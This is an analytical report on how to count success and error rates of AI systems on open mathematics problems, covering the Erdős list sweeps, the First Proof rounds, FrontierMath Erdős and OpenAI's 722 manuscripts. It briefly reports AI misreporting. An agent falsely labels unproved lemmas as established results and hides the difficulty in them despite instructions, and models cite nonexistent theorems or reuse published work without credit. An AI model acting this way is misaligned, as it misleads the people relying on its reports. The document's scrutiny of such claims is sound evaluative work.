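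For three more problems (397, 659 and 1089), Aletheia worked out a solution and the team later found one in the literature. Problem 397, on products of certain binomial coefficients, is nearly identical to a question from China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad, which a user of a problem-solving forum had called "too easy". *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) cites problem 397 among the "low-hanging fruit" of the Erdős list. The answer to problem 1089 was a passing remark in a 1981 paper. There is no record in Aletheia's log of it opening that paper, but there are many mentions of the paper's sequel. Feng and colleagues think it very likely that the model had absorbed the result in training and reproduced it without credit, which they call "subconscious plagiarism".

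The last five were apparently new, but only 652 and 1051 are complete solutions. The other three (654, 935 and 1040) each settle one of several questions in the problem. Aletheia therefore found eight proofs of intended questions by its own reasoning, or 1.1% of 700. Counting valid proofs of any reading gives as many as 58, or 8.3%, which is the 63 valid responses minus the five that relied on a known solution.

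The denominator of the proof-success rate is also uncertain. It should include only problems that are open and properly stated, but at least eight of the 700 already had a solution in the literature, others had faulty statements, and nobody knows how many more there are of either kind.

The count of new solutions also kept falling while the team investigated. It dropped from nine to five because of what people found in the literature, while the verdicts on correctness did not change. Searching the literature and checking the intended meaning took longer than checking the mathematics. Feng and colleagues call their classification an upper bound on novelty, and find it highly plausible that people had discovered the remaining solutions years ago and thought them too minor to publish. *LeanMarathon* (2026), a later paper on translating proofs into Lean, gives four as the number of problems that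 DeepMind reported solving autonomously that December.

Some of the 13 good responses still contained errors. The team cut an incorrect additional argument from three of them (problems 591, 654 and 1040). The solution to problem 652 cited a theorem from a 1992 paper that the team could not find, with incorrect exponents, but the reasoning worked with a genuine theorem from 1998 in its place. The graders treated each response as one claim and did not count errors they could repair. Counting every assertion separately would have given a different error rate.

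### The formal sweep

In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) removed the need to grade proofs by hand. They ran an agent on all 353 Erdős statements that contributors had by then written in Lean for Formal Conjectures, an open-source collection of unsolved problems. The agent uses the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro to draft a proof, then revises it using error messages from the Lean compiler. Any step without a proof carries the placeholder "sorry". The agent succeeded only if it produced a proof with no placeholders within 3,000 rounds.

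The agent proved nine of the 353 statements, or 2.5%. It made no claim about the other 344, so the error rate from false proofs is zero if the checking software is sound. Tsoukalas and colleagues describe the result as nine of 353 open Erdős problems, as do press reports such as The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems*. Adamczewski and Bloom break the nine statements down by problem.

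| Problem | Statements proved | What the proofs settle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 125, 152, 846 | 3 | The problem itself |
| 26 | 1 | A variant by another mathematician, whose answer also settles the original |
| 741 | 2 | Both parts, but part (i) only on one reading of "density" |
| 12 | 2 | Two of three parts, so the problem remains open |
| 138 | 1 | A variant by Erdős, so the problem remains open |

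Only the first four problems are unambiguously resolved. The success rate per problem is somewhat higher than four in 353, because some of the 353 statements are parts or variants of the same problem.

Problem 138 shows how far a variant can be from the main question. It concerns the van der Waerden numbers *W*(*k*), where *W*(*k*) is the smallest *N* such that every colouring of the whole numbers from 1 to *N* with two colours contains *k* evenly spaced numbers of the same colour. Erdős asked whether the *k*th root of *W*(*k*) grows without limit, which would mean that *W*(*k*) grows faster than any exponential. The agent proved the much weaker result that the gap between consecutive van der Waerden numbers grows without limit. The square numbers also have this property, since the gaps between 1, 4, 9 and 16 are 3, 5 and 7, but the *k*th root of *k*² approaches 1. A tally that lists Problem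 138 as solved therefore credits the agent with a conjecture it did not resolve.

### Problem 741 and the meaning of "density"

The first part of problem 741 concerns a set *A* of whole numbers and *A* + *A*, the set of all sums of two members of *A*. Suppose *A* + *A* has positive density, meaning roughly that it contains a fixed share of all whole numbers. Can one always split *A* into two parts so that the sums within each part also have positive density?

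There are at least three ways to make "density" precise, all based on how the share of the numbers from 1 to *N* that belong to the set changes as *N* grows. If the share approaches a single value, that value is the natural density. If it never settles, the set has no natural density, but it still has an upper density, the highest value the share keeps returning to, and a lower density, the lowest such value. For example, the share of numbers with an odd count of binary digits (1, then 4 to 7, then 16 to 31, and so on) swings forever between about one third and two thirds, so this set has a lower density of 1/3, an upper density of 2/3 and no natural density.

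The Lean statement first used natural density, and the agent disproved it. People then changed the statement to use upper density, and the agent proved that version. The lower-density version is still open, but Bloom's site now marks the problem as solved.

This result is hard to count because people chose the second statement after the agent had disproved the first. An evaluator who may revise a statement after each result gets several chances at the same problem, and the final tally does not show how many the evaluator used. Repairing a bad formulation is still proper, and in this case the agent's disproof exposed the ambiguity.

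Something similar happened with problem 125, where the agent first settled a natural-density version and people then changed the statement to lower density. The agent therefore produced at least 11 accepted proofs, the nine in the final count and the two that people set aside. Those two are 18% of the 11, but the true share may be higher because Tsoukalas and colleagues mention them as examples and give no total. A complete record of accepted proofs that experts rejected would have given the only kind of error rate that a formal sweep still has.

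### What Lean removed and what it left to people

The failed searches give an idea of what the checker kept out. Tsoukalas and colleagues looked at the most promising drafts for a random sample of the unsolved problems. The agent often put the whole difficulty into a single unproved lemma that was the original problem slightly reworded, and it kept doing so when told not to. In several drafts it marked a lemma as an established result from the literature when no such result existed. Such a lemma would look like an ordinary citation in a prose proof, but in Lean it remained a placeholder, so the proof was incomplete.

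After every success, experts still had to confirm that the Lean statement matched the meaning of the original conjecture. They had only a few lines to check instead of a whole proof, but the check required knowledge of the subject. Feng and colleagues say that formal verification would not have helped with any of their main difficulties, which were flawed statements, solutions hidden in the literature and uncredited borrowing.

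*OpenFrontiers* (Yao, Wang and Zhang, 2026) provides some evidence of how often existing Lean statements need revision. To build a benchmark of 200 research problems, Yao, Wang and Zhang used 93 statements from Formal Conjectures unchanged and adapted another 47, in some cases because the formal version required more than the original problem. The adapted statements are about a third of the 140, though some of the changes may not have corrected errors.

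Tsoukalas and colleagues also tested the agent on 492 open conjectures from an online encyclopedia of integer sequences. This test posed a harder version of the same problem because Gemini had translated the conjectures into Lean. As a safeguard, the agent first had to prove that each formal definition produced the correct opening terms of the sequence. Manual review confirmed 44 proofs as correctly formalized and previously unknown. The paper doesn't give the number of proofs before that review, so we can calculate a success rate of 9% but not an error rate.

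Lean also restricts what a system can attempt. Only a small part of published mathematics exists in Lean, so a system whose argument rests on a missing theorem has to prove that theorem first. Translations into Lean can also be long, and *LeanMarathon* describes an 8,513-line version of the paper that grew out of Aletheia's solution to problem 1051. A formal prover would not have produced the Gemini run's five literature finds, which were useful answers but not proofs. The success rates of 1.9% and 2.5% are not directly comparable, because they measure different kinds of success on different sets of problems.

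### How old the figures are

Better models now exist than those tested in either sweep. The seven problems from the formal sweep were probably all on the December list, since they were still open months later, but none are among Aletheia's 13 successes. The difference may be due to a newer model, the compiler's feedback or the longer search, and the results in the two papers are not enough to separate these effects.

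Yao and colleagues' collection gives a rough idea of the pace since then. It includes 110 problems that were open at the start of 2026 and had a solution they could locate by September, 40 of them from Bloom's list. According to the solution documents, an AI system produced the key mathematics in 14 of the 34 cases from January to June and in 41 of the 76 from July to September. These are selected successes with no count of attempts, so they do not give a new success rate. But the old rates probably do not describe current systems, given these results and the fact that by September a newer model had solved problems Bloom had picked for their difficulty.

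It is less clear which way the error rates have moved. A stronger model may make fewer false claims, or ones that take longer to refute. The list has also changed. Some of the easiest problems are gone, which lowers the chance of success on those that remain. Feng and colleagues also said they would propose corrected wording for the 50 problems that Aletheia had answered in an unintended sense. With those corrections, the same model could have a lower error rate on a second run without being any better at mathematics.

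## First Proof and FrontierMath Erdős: problems fixed before the test

In his 2026 lecture to the International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao summarized the debate about AI and mathematics in one sentence with blanks to fill in: some AI tools will, at some expense and with some human supervision, accomplish some research-level tasks in some fields, with some success rate and at some level of quality. People who disagree about what AI can do often fill in the blanks differently, and Tao complains that most of the evidence is too incomplete to fill them in. People who announce results often leave out their failures, the number of attempts, the computing cost, the amount of human scaffolding, and how much of the answer was already in the literature.

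Adamczewski and Bloom sort these complaints into four shortcomings: reporting bias, undisclosed costs, undisclosed human help, and contamination (the solution, or much of it, was already in the model's training data). As a fifth, they add that nobody systematically compares different models on the same problems, so a new model may get the credit for a proof that an older one would have found if given the problem.

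Publishing the list of problems before the test deals with reporting bias, because a problem that no system solves stays in the denominator. But a company can still try each problem fifty times, take advice from experts and submit its best answer. Two 2026 projects, First Proof and FrontierMath Erdős, fixed their problems in advance but controlled these other choices to very different degrees.

### First Proof's experimental round

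In February 2026, eleven mathematicians released ten questions from their own research (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof*). Most were lemmas, small results needed to prove a larger theorem. The mathematicians had already answered each question with a proof of about five pages or less, but had not put the proofs online. They posted encrypted answers and gave everyone about a week to try the questions.

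The team had also tried publicly available models, allowing one attempt per question with no follow-up. According to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, the models could produce confident proofs for all ten problems, but only those for the ninth and tenth were correct. If each problem counts as one claim, the error rate is 80%. The rate per proof may be higher, because the team used more than one model and a problem counts as solved if any model got it right.

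Even these problems were not entirely free of contamination. A proof nearly identical to the one for problem 9 turned out to exist already. A sketch of the proof for problem 1 was in an archived copy of its author's website, but the models failed to fill in the gaps.

OpenAI ran an internal model, still in training, on all ten problems. On 14 February its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that he and his colleagues believed six of the solutions had "a high chance of being correct". According to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), the company had thought its proof for problem 2 likely correct, but changed its mind after reading the organizers' commentary and other people's analysis. By 20 February it still trusted five proofs, for problems 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10, and was reviewing several others.

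At least one of the six proofs that OpenAI's own staff had selected as trustworthy was wrong, an error rate of at least 17%. If the other five are correct, the error rate among all ten attempts is between 10% and 50%.

These figures reflect human help as well as the model's own work. OpenAI's researchers sometimes suggested that it retry strategies that had looked promising, and they asked it to expand parts of some proofs after experts commented. For some problems, they chose the best of a few attempts. The company conceded that the process was less clean than a properly controlled evaluation. Silicon Reckoner's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* objects that such human input was strictly against the rules, though the organizers enforced no rules.

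Google's Aletheia, the agent from the December sweep of the Erdős list, appeared to solve six of the ten, though experts disagreed about one. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports that the two companies together solved as many as eight, at least partially. People using public models solved three. The same ten problems gave counts of two, three, five, six and eight, depending on who tried and whose results were pooled.

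Nobody can calculate an error rate for the round as a whole, because the organizers did not grade the submissions. The mathematician Daniel Litt said the models had also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage". Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences reports that some solutions were nearly impossible to vet.

### Thirty referees and 39 submissions

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the second round, which the organizers ran themselves. They used ten new problems from ten areas of mathematics, each with an unpublished human proof of at most eight pages. Each AI system had one attempt at the problems and 24 hours to finish. The organizers accepted only systems that used publicly available models and turned down offers to test companies' internal ones.

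Four systems took part. One was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with a single prompt, and the other three were harnesses built by university teams. A harness is a program that calls a model many times and combines or checks its answers. The four systems produced 39 submissions instead of 40 because errors in OpenAI's interface stopped ProofCouncil from submitting anything for problem 6.

Thirty mathematicians graded the submissions at a meeting at Harvard in June. Two or three specialists read each one without knowing which system had written it, and the editors combined their reports into a single verdict. A submission passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. Referees counted a revision as minor if they judged that a knowledgeable mathematician could make it so reliably that nobody would need to check it.

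The editors rated five of the 39 submissions essentially flawless, asked for minor revisions to 12 and major revisions to three, and rejected the other 19. If major revisions count as failures, 22 submissions failed, or 56%.

| System | Main model | Submissions | Passed | Failure rate | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zürich and Aarhus) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 9 | 6 | 33% | $3,186 |
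| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 10 | 5 | 50% | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 10 | 5 | 50% | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 | 1 | 90% | $1,014 |
| All four | | 39 | 17 | 56% | $9,116 |

The overall failure rate depends heavily on which systems entered. Timeouts corrupted Momus's run, and without Momus the failure rate is 45% (13 of 29).

Spending more improved the results somewhat, but not reliably. *ProofCouncil* (2026), the paper about the Zürich and Aarhus system, compares the system with the single prompt on the nine problems that both answered. ProofCouncil solved six at about $350 per problem, and the single prompt solved four at about $12. The UCLA harness cost 41 times as much as the single prompt and passed on the same five problems.

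### From a failure rate to an error rate

Four of the 22 failed submissions were not presented as complete solutions. ProofCouncil's answer to problem 4 included a clear statement that it did not prove the main result. The UCLA answer to problem 5 and the Momus answers to problems 2 and 5 were also described as incomplete. Without these four, 18 of 35 submissions failed, an error rate of 51%. A few others are hard to classify. For example, the Momus answer to problem 9 is labeled partial at the start, but much of it is written as if it were complete.

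None of the four admissions of failure came from ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. Its prompt instructed it to work very hard and not to return "until a complete proof is achieved", which discourages such admissions and may have raised the error rate.

Some of its failures would be difficult for a user to spot. On problem 4, it deduced the answer in a few lines from a theorem it attributed to an earlier paper by the problem's author, Larry Guth, but the paper contains no such theorem. On problem 5, it claimed a complete and unconditional proof, but the proof depended on a published result that the model cited as holding everywhere, when it holds only "almost everywhere". The editors thought a non-expert would struggle to isolate this mistake.

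The grading was lenient about attribution. The organizers told referees not to grade a correct and comprehensible solution lower than "minor revisions", even if its citations were bad. All three passing solutions to problem 2 closely followed a recent paper by Richard Schwartz, who had contributed the problem, without properly crediting it. One copied his arguments line by line in places, including the labels on his diagrams, and the editors wrote that a human submission like this would probably be rejected immediately. If these three had failed, the failure rate would have been 64%.

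A passing answer could also be partial. Problem 3 asks for which probabilities *p* a certain inequality always holds. The mathematicians who posed it had proved the inequality only for *p* up to 10^−46, although they suspect it holds up to 1/3. ProofCouncil passed by proving it for a different set of values, including 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and finding counterexamples for most values above 1/3.

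### Seven out of ten is the best of four

Tao's lecture and the organizers' own summary give a more favourable figure for this round: seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, reports that the best model got "six or seven of the 10 questions basically right". ProofCouncil received passing grades on six problems, and the organizers thought it would plausibly have solved problem 6 as well if its run had not crashed. Nature reported that the models "didn’t live up to the problem-solving skills of top mathematicians". These statements are all compatible with a failure rate of 56%.

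The count of seven includes every problem on which at least one of the four submissions passed. It includes problems 3 and 5, although three of the four submissions failed on each. A mathematician given all four answers to problem 5 would still have had to work out which one was correct. Reporting the best of several answers gives the success rate for someone who can always identify a correct answer, and the First Proof team needed thirty specialists to come close to doing that.

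If every submission had an independent 44% chance of passing, at least one of four would pass on about 90% of problems. The actual figure is 70% because the systems tended to succeed and fail on the same problems, which is unsurprising because three of them relied mainly on the same model. ProofCouncil solved six problems by itself. Adding the other three systems raised the total only to seven, and the extra problem was the one on which ProofCouncil had crashed.

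### FrontierMath Erdős

Humans had already solved all the First Proof problems. The 68 conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős were all open in August 2026. Bloom chose them as the most difficult and interesting of the 652 unsolved problems on his site. A problem qualified only if a human's solution to it would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

Each model got one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. It had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, and a separate program checked the result. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68, or 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none.

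Astra proved problem 126, which concerns the prime factors of sums, for $247, and disproved problem 74 for $218. Problem 74 is about infinite graphs whose finite pieces can almost be coloured with two colours. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that such a graph could still need infinitely many colours, however close its pieces came to being two-colourable. Astra showed that three colours are enough if the pieces come close enough.

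As in DeepMind's formal sweep, the 3% is a success rate per problem, and the benchmark gives no error rate among claims. The success rate may also understate the model's mathematical ability, since a model could find a proof and then exhaust its budget translating it into Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) points out that the proof of the unit distance result took 18 pages in ordinary prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

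### What larger budgets and more attempts add

A pricing error shows how much the score depends on the budget. OpenAI had not published its prices for Astra at the time of the test, so Epoch's software calculated Astra's costs at GPT-5.6 Sol's rates. The real prices were about twice as high, and attempts that reached the $300 limit had actually cost between $545 and $572. Astra disproved problem 1 in the same run, but this cost $405, so Adamczewski and Bloom left the result out of the score after recalculating the costs.

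Problem 1 has been open since 1931, when Erdős was 18, and he called it "perhaps my first serious problem". Astra's progress on it does not affect the official score.

Epoch made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and varying the set-up. In these attempts, Astra solved problems 1, 548 and 571, in addition to the two in the official score. By 29 October, someone had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to the benchmark page that accompanies Adamczewski and Bloom's paper. This total includes solutions found with or without AI, many of which came from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month.

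| What counts as a success | Resolved | Share of 68 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Astra, one attempt, $200 limit | 0 | 0% |
| Astra, one attempt, $300 limit (official score) | 2 | 2.9% |
| Astra, the same attempt, limit of about $550 | 3 | 4.4% |
| Astra, any of Epoch's attempts | 5 | 7.4% |
| Anyone, by any method, by 29 October | 17 | 25% |

The first row follows from the costs of the two official solutions and assumes that Astra would have worked the same way with a smaller budget. It may not have, because the agent has access to its remaining budget and paces itself accordingly. The last row has the same weakness as the announcements Tao complained about, because the outside solutions have no common budget or count of attempts, even though the list of problems is fixed.

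Extra attempts had diminishing returns. Epoch AI estimates that the official run cost roughly $20,000, or about $10,000 per solution, and that all attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per solution. Repeating an attempt helps only if the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, as Astra did on three of the five problems.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
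| --- | --- | --- |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Five of the 68 problems, or 7.4%, count as solved if any attempt at them worked. Based on the success rates in this table, a single attempt at each of those five would be expected to solve about 3.2 (1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/3), or 4.7% of the 68. This estimate is rough because there were few attempts and their budgets differed.

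A few failed attempts don't establish that Astra can't solve a conjecture. Of the other 63 conjectures, 56 had two to five completed attempts each, 172 in total, and none succeeded. But if Astra had a one-in-three chance of solving a conjecture on each attempt, it would still fail three times in a row about 30% of the time. Astra may therefore have been able to solve some of the 63 at these budgets.

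### How uncertain 2 out of 68 is

With only two successes in 68 conjectures, chance has a large effect on the score. The 95% confidence interval, a range of true success rates reasonably compatible with the result, runs from 0.4% to 10.2%, so its highest rate is about 25 times its lowest. If Astra's true rate on conjectures like these were 10.2%, it would solve two or fewer out of 68 only 2.5% of the time, and if the rate were 0.4%, it would solve two or more equally rarely.

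For the four models that solved nothing, the same method gives an interval from 0% to 5.3%. The benchmark page instead shows error bars of one standard error, about two percentage points for Astra. The usual standard error formula gives zero when there are no successes, even though 68 failures don't rule out future success.

The two intervals overlap, so the official scores alone are weak evidence that Astra is better than any particular other model. If two equally good models solved two conjectures between them, a given one of them would solve both about a quarter of the time. The repeated attempts are stronger evidence, because Astra solved problem 74 six times out of six, which would be very unlikely if its first success had been a fluke. On a first inspection, these solutions used three distinct arguments.

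They also suggest that a second official run would probably produce a similar score. All ten of Astra's successes on problems 74 and 126 cost less than $300, and all four on the other problems cost more. The interval describes how well Astra would do on a larger set of similar conjectures, rather than on a second run. It assumes that these 68 were drawn at random from that set, but Bloom picked his favourites.

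The calculation also treats the 68 results as independent, but some are linked. Three of the conjectures are rival answers to the Hadwiger–Nelson problem, which asks how many colours are needed to colour the plane so that no two points one unit apart share a colour. The answer is known to be 5, 6 or 7, so a proof of any one of these would settle all three conjectures. Another seven concern Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers whose pairwise sums are all different. Bloom thinks it would be surprising if a single new insight solved all seven, but it is possible, and the score would then rise by ten percentage points.

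First Proof's small size matters even more. The interval for seven successes in ten problems runs from 35% to 93%. The 39 submissions all cover the same ten problems, so they are weaker evidence about mathematics in general than answers to 39 different problems would be.

### Do hard, curated problems represent what users ask?

Both tests use problems that experts chose for their difficulty, but most people who ask an AI system for a proof are not trying to settle a famous conjecture. The error rate on these tests may therefore be a poor estimate of the rate in ordinary use.

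Bloom had criticized the use of his site as a benchmark, partly because its problems vary widely in difficulty, which Tao also warned about. A score on the whole list would mostly measure how many easy problems were left. Bloom selected about a tenth of the open problems, which made each success meaningful to specialists. Epoch AI acknowledges that the selection is highly subjective and that the benchmark is not a sample of all mathematics.

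First Proof was closer to ordinary use from the start, because its team wanted to know how AI could help working mathematicians and considered contest questions too artificial to show this. The team describes its first ten questions as coming from "the true distribution of questions that mathematicians are currently working on". But it tested roughly 20 questions to find those ten, partly to find the limit of what the models could solve. For the second round, the contributors tried their problems on several public models with a 30-minute limit, and the models solved none of the final ten. Limits on proof length also removed problems that need long arguments. The sample therefore leaves out both the easiest and the hardest questions that come up in research.

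The choice of problems can affect the success rate more than any other part of the design. GPT-5.5 Pro passed on five of ten First Proof problems for about $12 each, while GPT-5.5 solved none of Bloom's 68 conjectures with $300 for each. The comparison isn't exact, because the models are different versions and GPT-5.5 Pro wrote prose for referees while GPT-5.5 had to write Lean. Still, such different results from closely related models show that neither success rate can simply be applied to a new question.

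The objection is therefore right about the percentages, but the tests are still useful because someone who knew the mix of questions that users ask could combine rates from several fixed sets to estimate an overall rate. If nine tenths of the questions resembled First Proof's and the rest resembled Bloom's, a model with success rates of 50% on the first kind and 0% on the second would solve 45% of them. If the proportions were reversed, it would solve 5%. Neither project measured the mix of users' questions, and both left out the routine questions that probably make up much of it.

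## OpenAI's 722 mathematical manuscripts

Outsiders ran First Proof and FrontierMath Erdős. AI companies also test their models on open problems privately, and they alone decide which results to publish. OpenAI released two collections of such results in 2026, with ten results in August and 722 manuscripts in October.

### Ten results for $2,000

The ten August results came from an internal version of Astra, the model OpenAI began rolling out a month later. They include new limits on how densely spheres can be packed in high dimensions, and the first example of a group (a kind of algebraic structure) that lacks a property called soficity. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* estimates that the tokens (the units of text the company charges for) needed to find the solutions would cost roughly $2,000. People then used the same model to prepare the manuscripts,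 and the model translated every argument into Lean.

OpenAI called the ten results "a selection" but did not say how many problems it had tried. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the software developer Willison (2026) remarked that OpenAI had not said how many problems it had spent money on without solving them. He took the $2,000 to be the cost of each result, but OpenAI gives it as the total.

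Senén Barro, a computer scientist at the University of Santiago de Compostela, accepted that the proofs were correct but made the same complaint about the cost. In Science Media Centre Spain's *OpenAI announces the results of ten mathematical research problems*, he compared OpenAI to someone who wins 20,000 euros in the Christmas lottery and mentions only the 20 euros they paid for the winning ticket. The profit is much smaller if they spent 5,000 euros on tickets.

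Failed attempts can cost far more in total than successful ones. In the official run of FrontierMath Erdős, Astra's two successes together cost $465, while the whole run cost roughly $20,000, or 43 times as much. If the same multiple applied to the August results, the full search would have cost about $86,000. The real multiple could be far smaller or larger, because OpenAI may have chosen easier problems or tried many more of them.

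The dispute that followed was about novelty. OpenAI had originally written that there had been "no progress on the main result for at least a decade" on the problems. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, experts found that two of the most exciting results used recent ideas without proper credit. Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University said that the sphere-packing proof depended on an argument that he and a collaborator had published in 2016, and he accused OpenAI of research misconduct. Francesco Fournier-Facio of Cambridge traced the key step in the result on groups to papers from 2016 and 2019, which he took as evidence that people had not been stuck on the problem.

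If Fournier-Facio is right, the claim of a decade without progress was false for at least one of the ten problems. The sphere-packing case is borderline, since Miller's paper was about ten years old. Either way, the company's mistake was in how it described the proofs, as it had been when Kevin Weil announced ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems. Fournier-Facio thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to attribute the ideas in the paper itself, and he blamed the company's publicity. OpenAI changed the wording of its announcement. A spokesperson told Scientific American that the company took responsibility for the results being correct and planned small updates to the paper that week.

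### What the advisory group recommended

On 21 September, OpenAI claimed in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that a new internal model, in training since 28 August, had resolved a famous problem about the equations of fluid motion and more than 100 other long-standing open problems. OpenAI did not say what the others were, so nobody outside the company could check whether the model had resolved them.

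OpenAI had approached several mathematicians about forming an external advisory board. With the company's agreement, they set up an independent group instead, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). Its nine unpaid members include Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and Edward Witten. They advise any AI company but have no power over its decisions.

The group asked mathematicians how such results should be released and received over 600 replies. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) opens with a request that AI companies stop testing advanced problems on models that other scientists cannot use. The rest advises companies that continue anyway to release significant results as soon as possible, search the literature for related ideas and cite them, and formalize proofs as far as possible. If formalizing a proof would take too long, the company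 should state clearly how much of the proof it has formalized.

One recommendation is that a company releasing many results at once should say how many other problems "of comparable difficulty" its models tried and failed to solve, and explain how it chose the problems. The condition about difficulty is useful because a company could otherwise raise its success rate by adding hundreds of routine questions, and a critic could lower it by counting attempts at problems that nobody expects to be solved this century.

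### What OpenAI disclosed in October

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on GitHub, a website for sharing code. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI sorted them into 372 families of related results. A family can contain a main result, companion arguments, consequences and alternative proofs. The manuscripts came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave an unreleased model roughly 4,000 problems.

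OpenAI wrote in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it had drawn on the advisory group's recommendations. It followed some of them only in part.

| AGMAI's recommendation | What OpenAI provided |
| --- | --- |
| The name of the model | "An internal frontier model" |
| The prompts | No full prompts |
| A summary of the reasoning behind each result | Summaries for 10 of the 372 families |
| The time and cost of each result | An average, equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro |
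| Formal proofs as far as possible | Formal proofs for about 42% of main results |
| The number of comparable problems that the model failed to solve | A total of about 4,000 problems posed, with no list of failures |
| A repository that no AI company controls | OpenAI's own repository, while it looks into alternatives |

The advisory group also wanted to know how the problems were chosen. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some problems were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they suspected the model had posed them itself, rather than anyone at OpenAI. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not answer the magazine's question about this.

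OpenAI published the manuscripts it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Selecting for significance doesn't filter out errors, because a false proof of a famous conjecture looks as significant as a true one. OpenAI presumably also left out proofs it knew to be wrong, but it is unclear how closely anyone had read the rest. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, a company representative told Retraction Watch that about half of the results were released without full verification.

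OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper was a single AI agent's response to a single prompt. The exceptions include work on the Riemann zeta function. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, said people should treat such claims as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can replicate the results.

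In *New Math from OpenAI*, the blogger thezvi (2026) quotes part of a prompt saying that even if a problem was "open", the model should "resolve it and present a full solution". This may have discouraged the model from admitting failure, like the similar prompt for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro in First Proof's second round.

Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reports the advisory group's statement that taking part in the release did not amount to validating the results. This contradicts Engadget, which also wrote that the group had confirmed the breakthroughs.

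### Why 18% and 9% are not success rates

Dividing the 722 manuscripts by 4,000 problems gives 18%, but this is wrong as a success rate because it counts several manuscripts about the same result as several solved problems. The manuscripts fall into 372 families, with an average of almost two manuscripts each. Dividing the number of families by 4,000 gives 9.3%.

Families are closer to problems, but not the same. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) equates the two and reports "at least 372" solved problems. But one family may answer two of the questions that OpenAI posed, and some families contain only partial progress. For example, the Riemann hypothesis states that all of the zeta function's important zeros lie on one line, and the manuscript on the function claims only to exclude them from part of the region where they might otherwise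 be. This would be a remarkable advance if correct, but the hypothesis would remain open.

Some published results may also be wrong, which would lower the success rate, while correct solutions that OpenAI considered too minor to publish would raise it. Suppose that each of the 372 families answers one problem, that 37 of those answers are wrong, and that OpenAI held back 200 such solutions. The model would then have solved 535 of the 4,000 problems, or 13.4%. With no solutions held back, the figure would be 8.4%. OpenAI has not published anything that shows which figure is closer to the truth.

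The average computing time of three hours per published result leaves out failed attempts, as does the $2,000 figure from August. If the model spent three hours on every problem, the evaluation would have taken about 12,000 hours of ChatGPT Pro, of which the 372 families account for 1,100. Failed attempts may have taken longer, because the model can stop once it finds a proof.

OpenAI has also not said how many of the other problems the model wrongly claimed to have solved, so researchers can use the release only to study the error rate among the claims that OpenAI chose to publish.

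### The first day's corrections

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts on 7 October, less than 24 hours after publishing them. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* includes the company's explanation that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and that the other two depended on a construction from it. On the same day, OpenAI revised 14 more manuscripts. The changes included repairing proofs, correcting statements, clarifying hypotheses and fixing one outdated citation.

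Accounts differ on who found the errors. Fakti.bg reports that OpenAI said it found them in an internal audit. Infobae, citing Scientific American, credits outside experts. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* first credits researchers with finding errors, then credits OpenAI when describing the withdrawals.

How to interpret the three withdrawals depends on how the manuscripts were checked. Three would be encouraging if the company had systematically reread all 722, but if a few specialists had opened the papers closest to their own work, three withdrawals within a day would suggest that many more errors remained. OpenAI's 14 simultaneous revisions make some internal review likely, but nobody has said how much of the collection it covered.

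The record of later corrections is less precise. On 29 November, Infobae still reported three withdrawals. Citing The Conversation, it added that other papers had been corrected for flaws that invalidated their conclusions, but it did not say how many. Some may be among the 14 from the first day. OpenAI records corrections as new versions and keeps the old ones public, so anyone can compare them and decide which changes to count as errors.

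### A floor and a ceiling

The known errors and the unverified claims give worst-case bounds on the error rate if both use the same unit. The withdrawals are a share of manuscripts (three of 722, or 0.4%), but the formal proofs cover a share of main results (42%, leaving 58% without one), so 0.4% to 58% would not be a valid range for the error rate.

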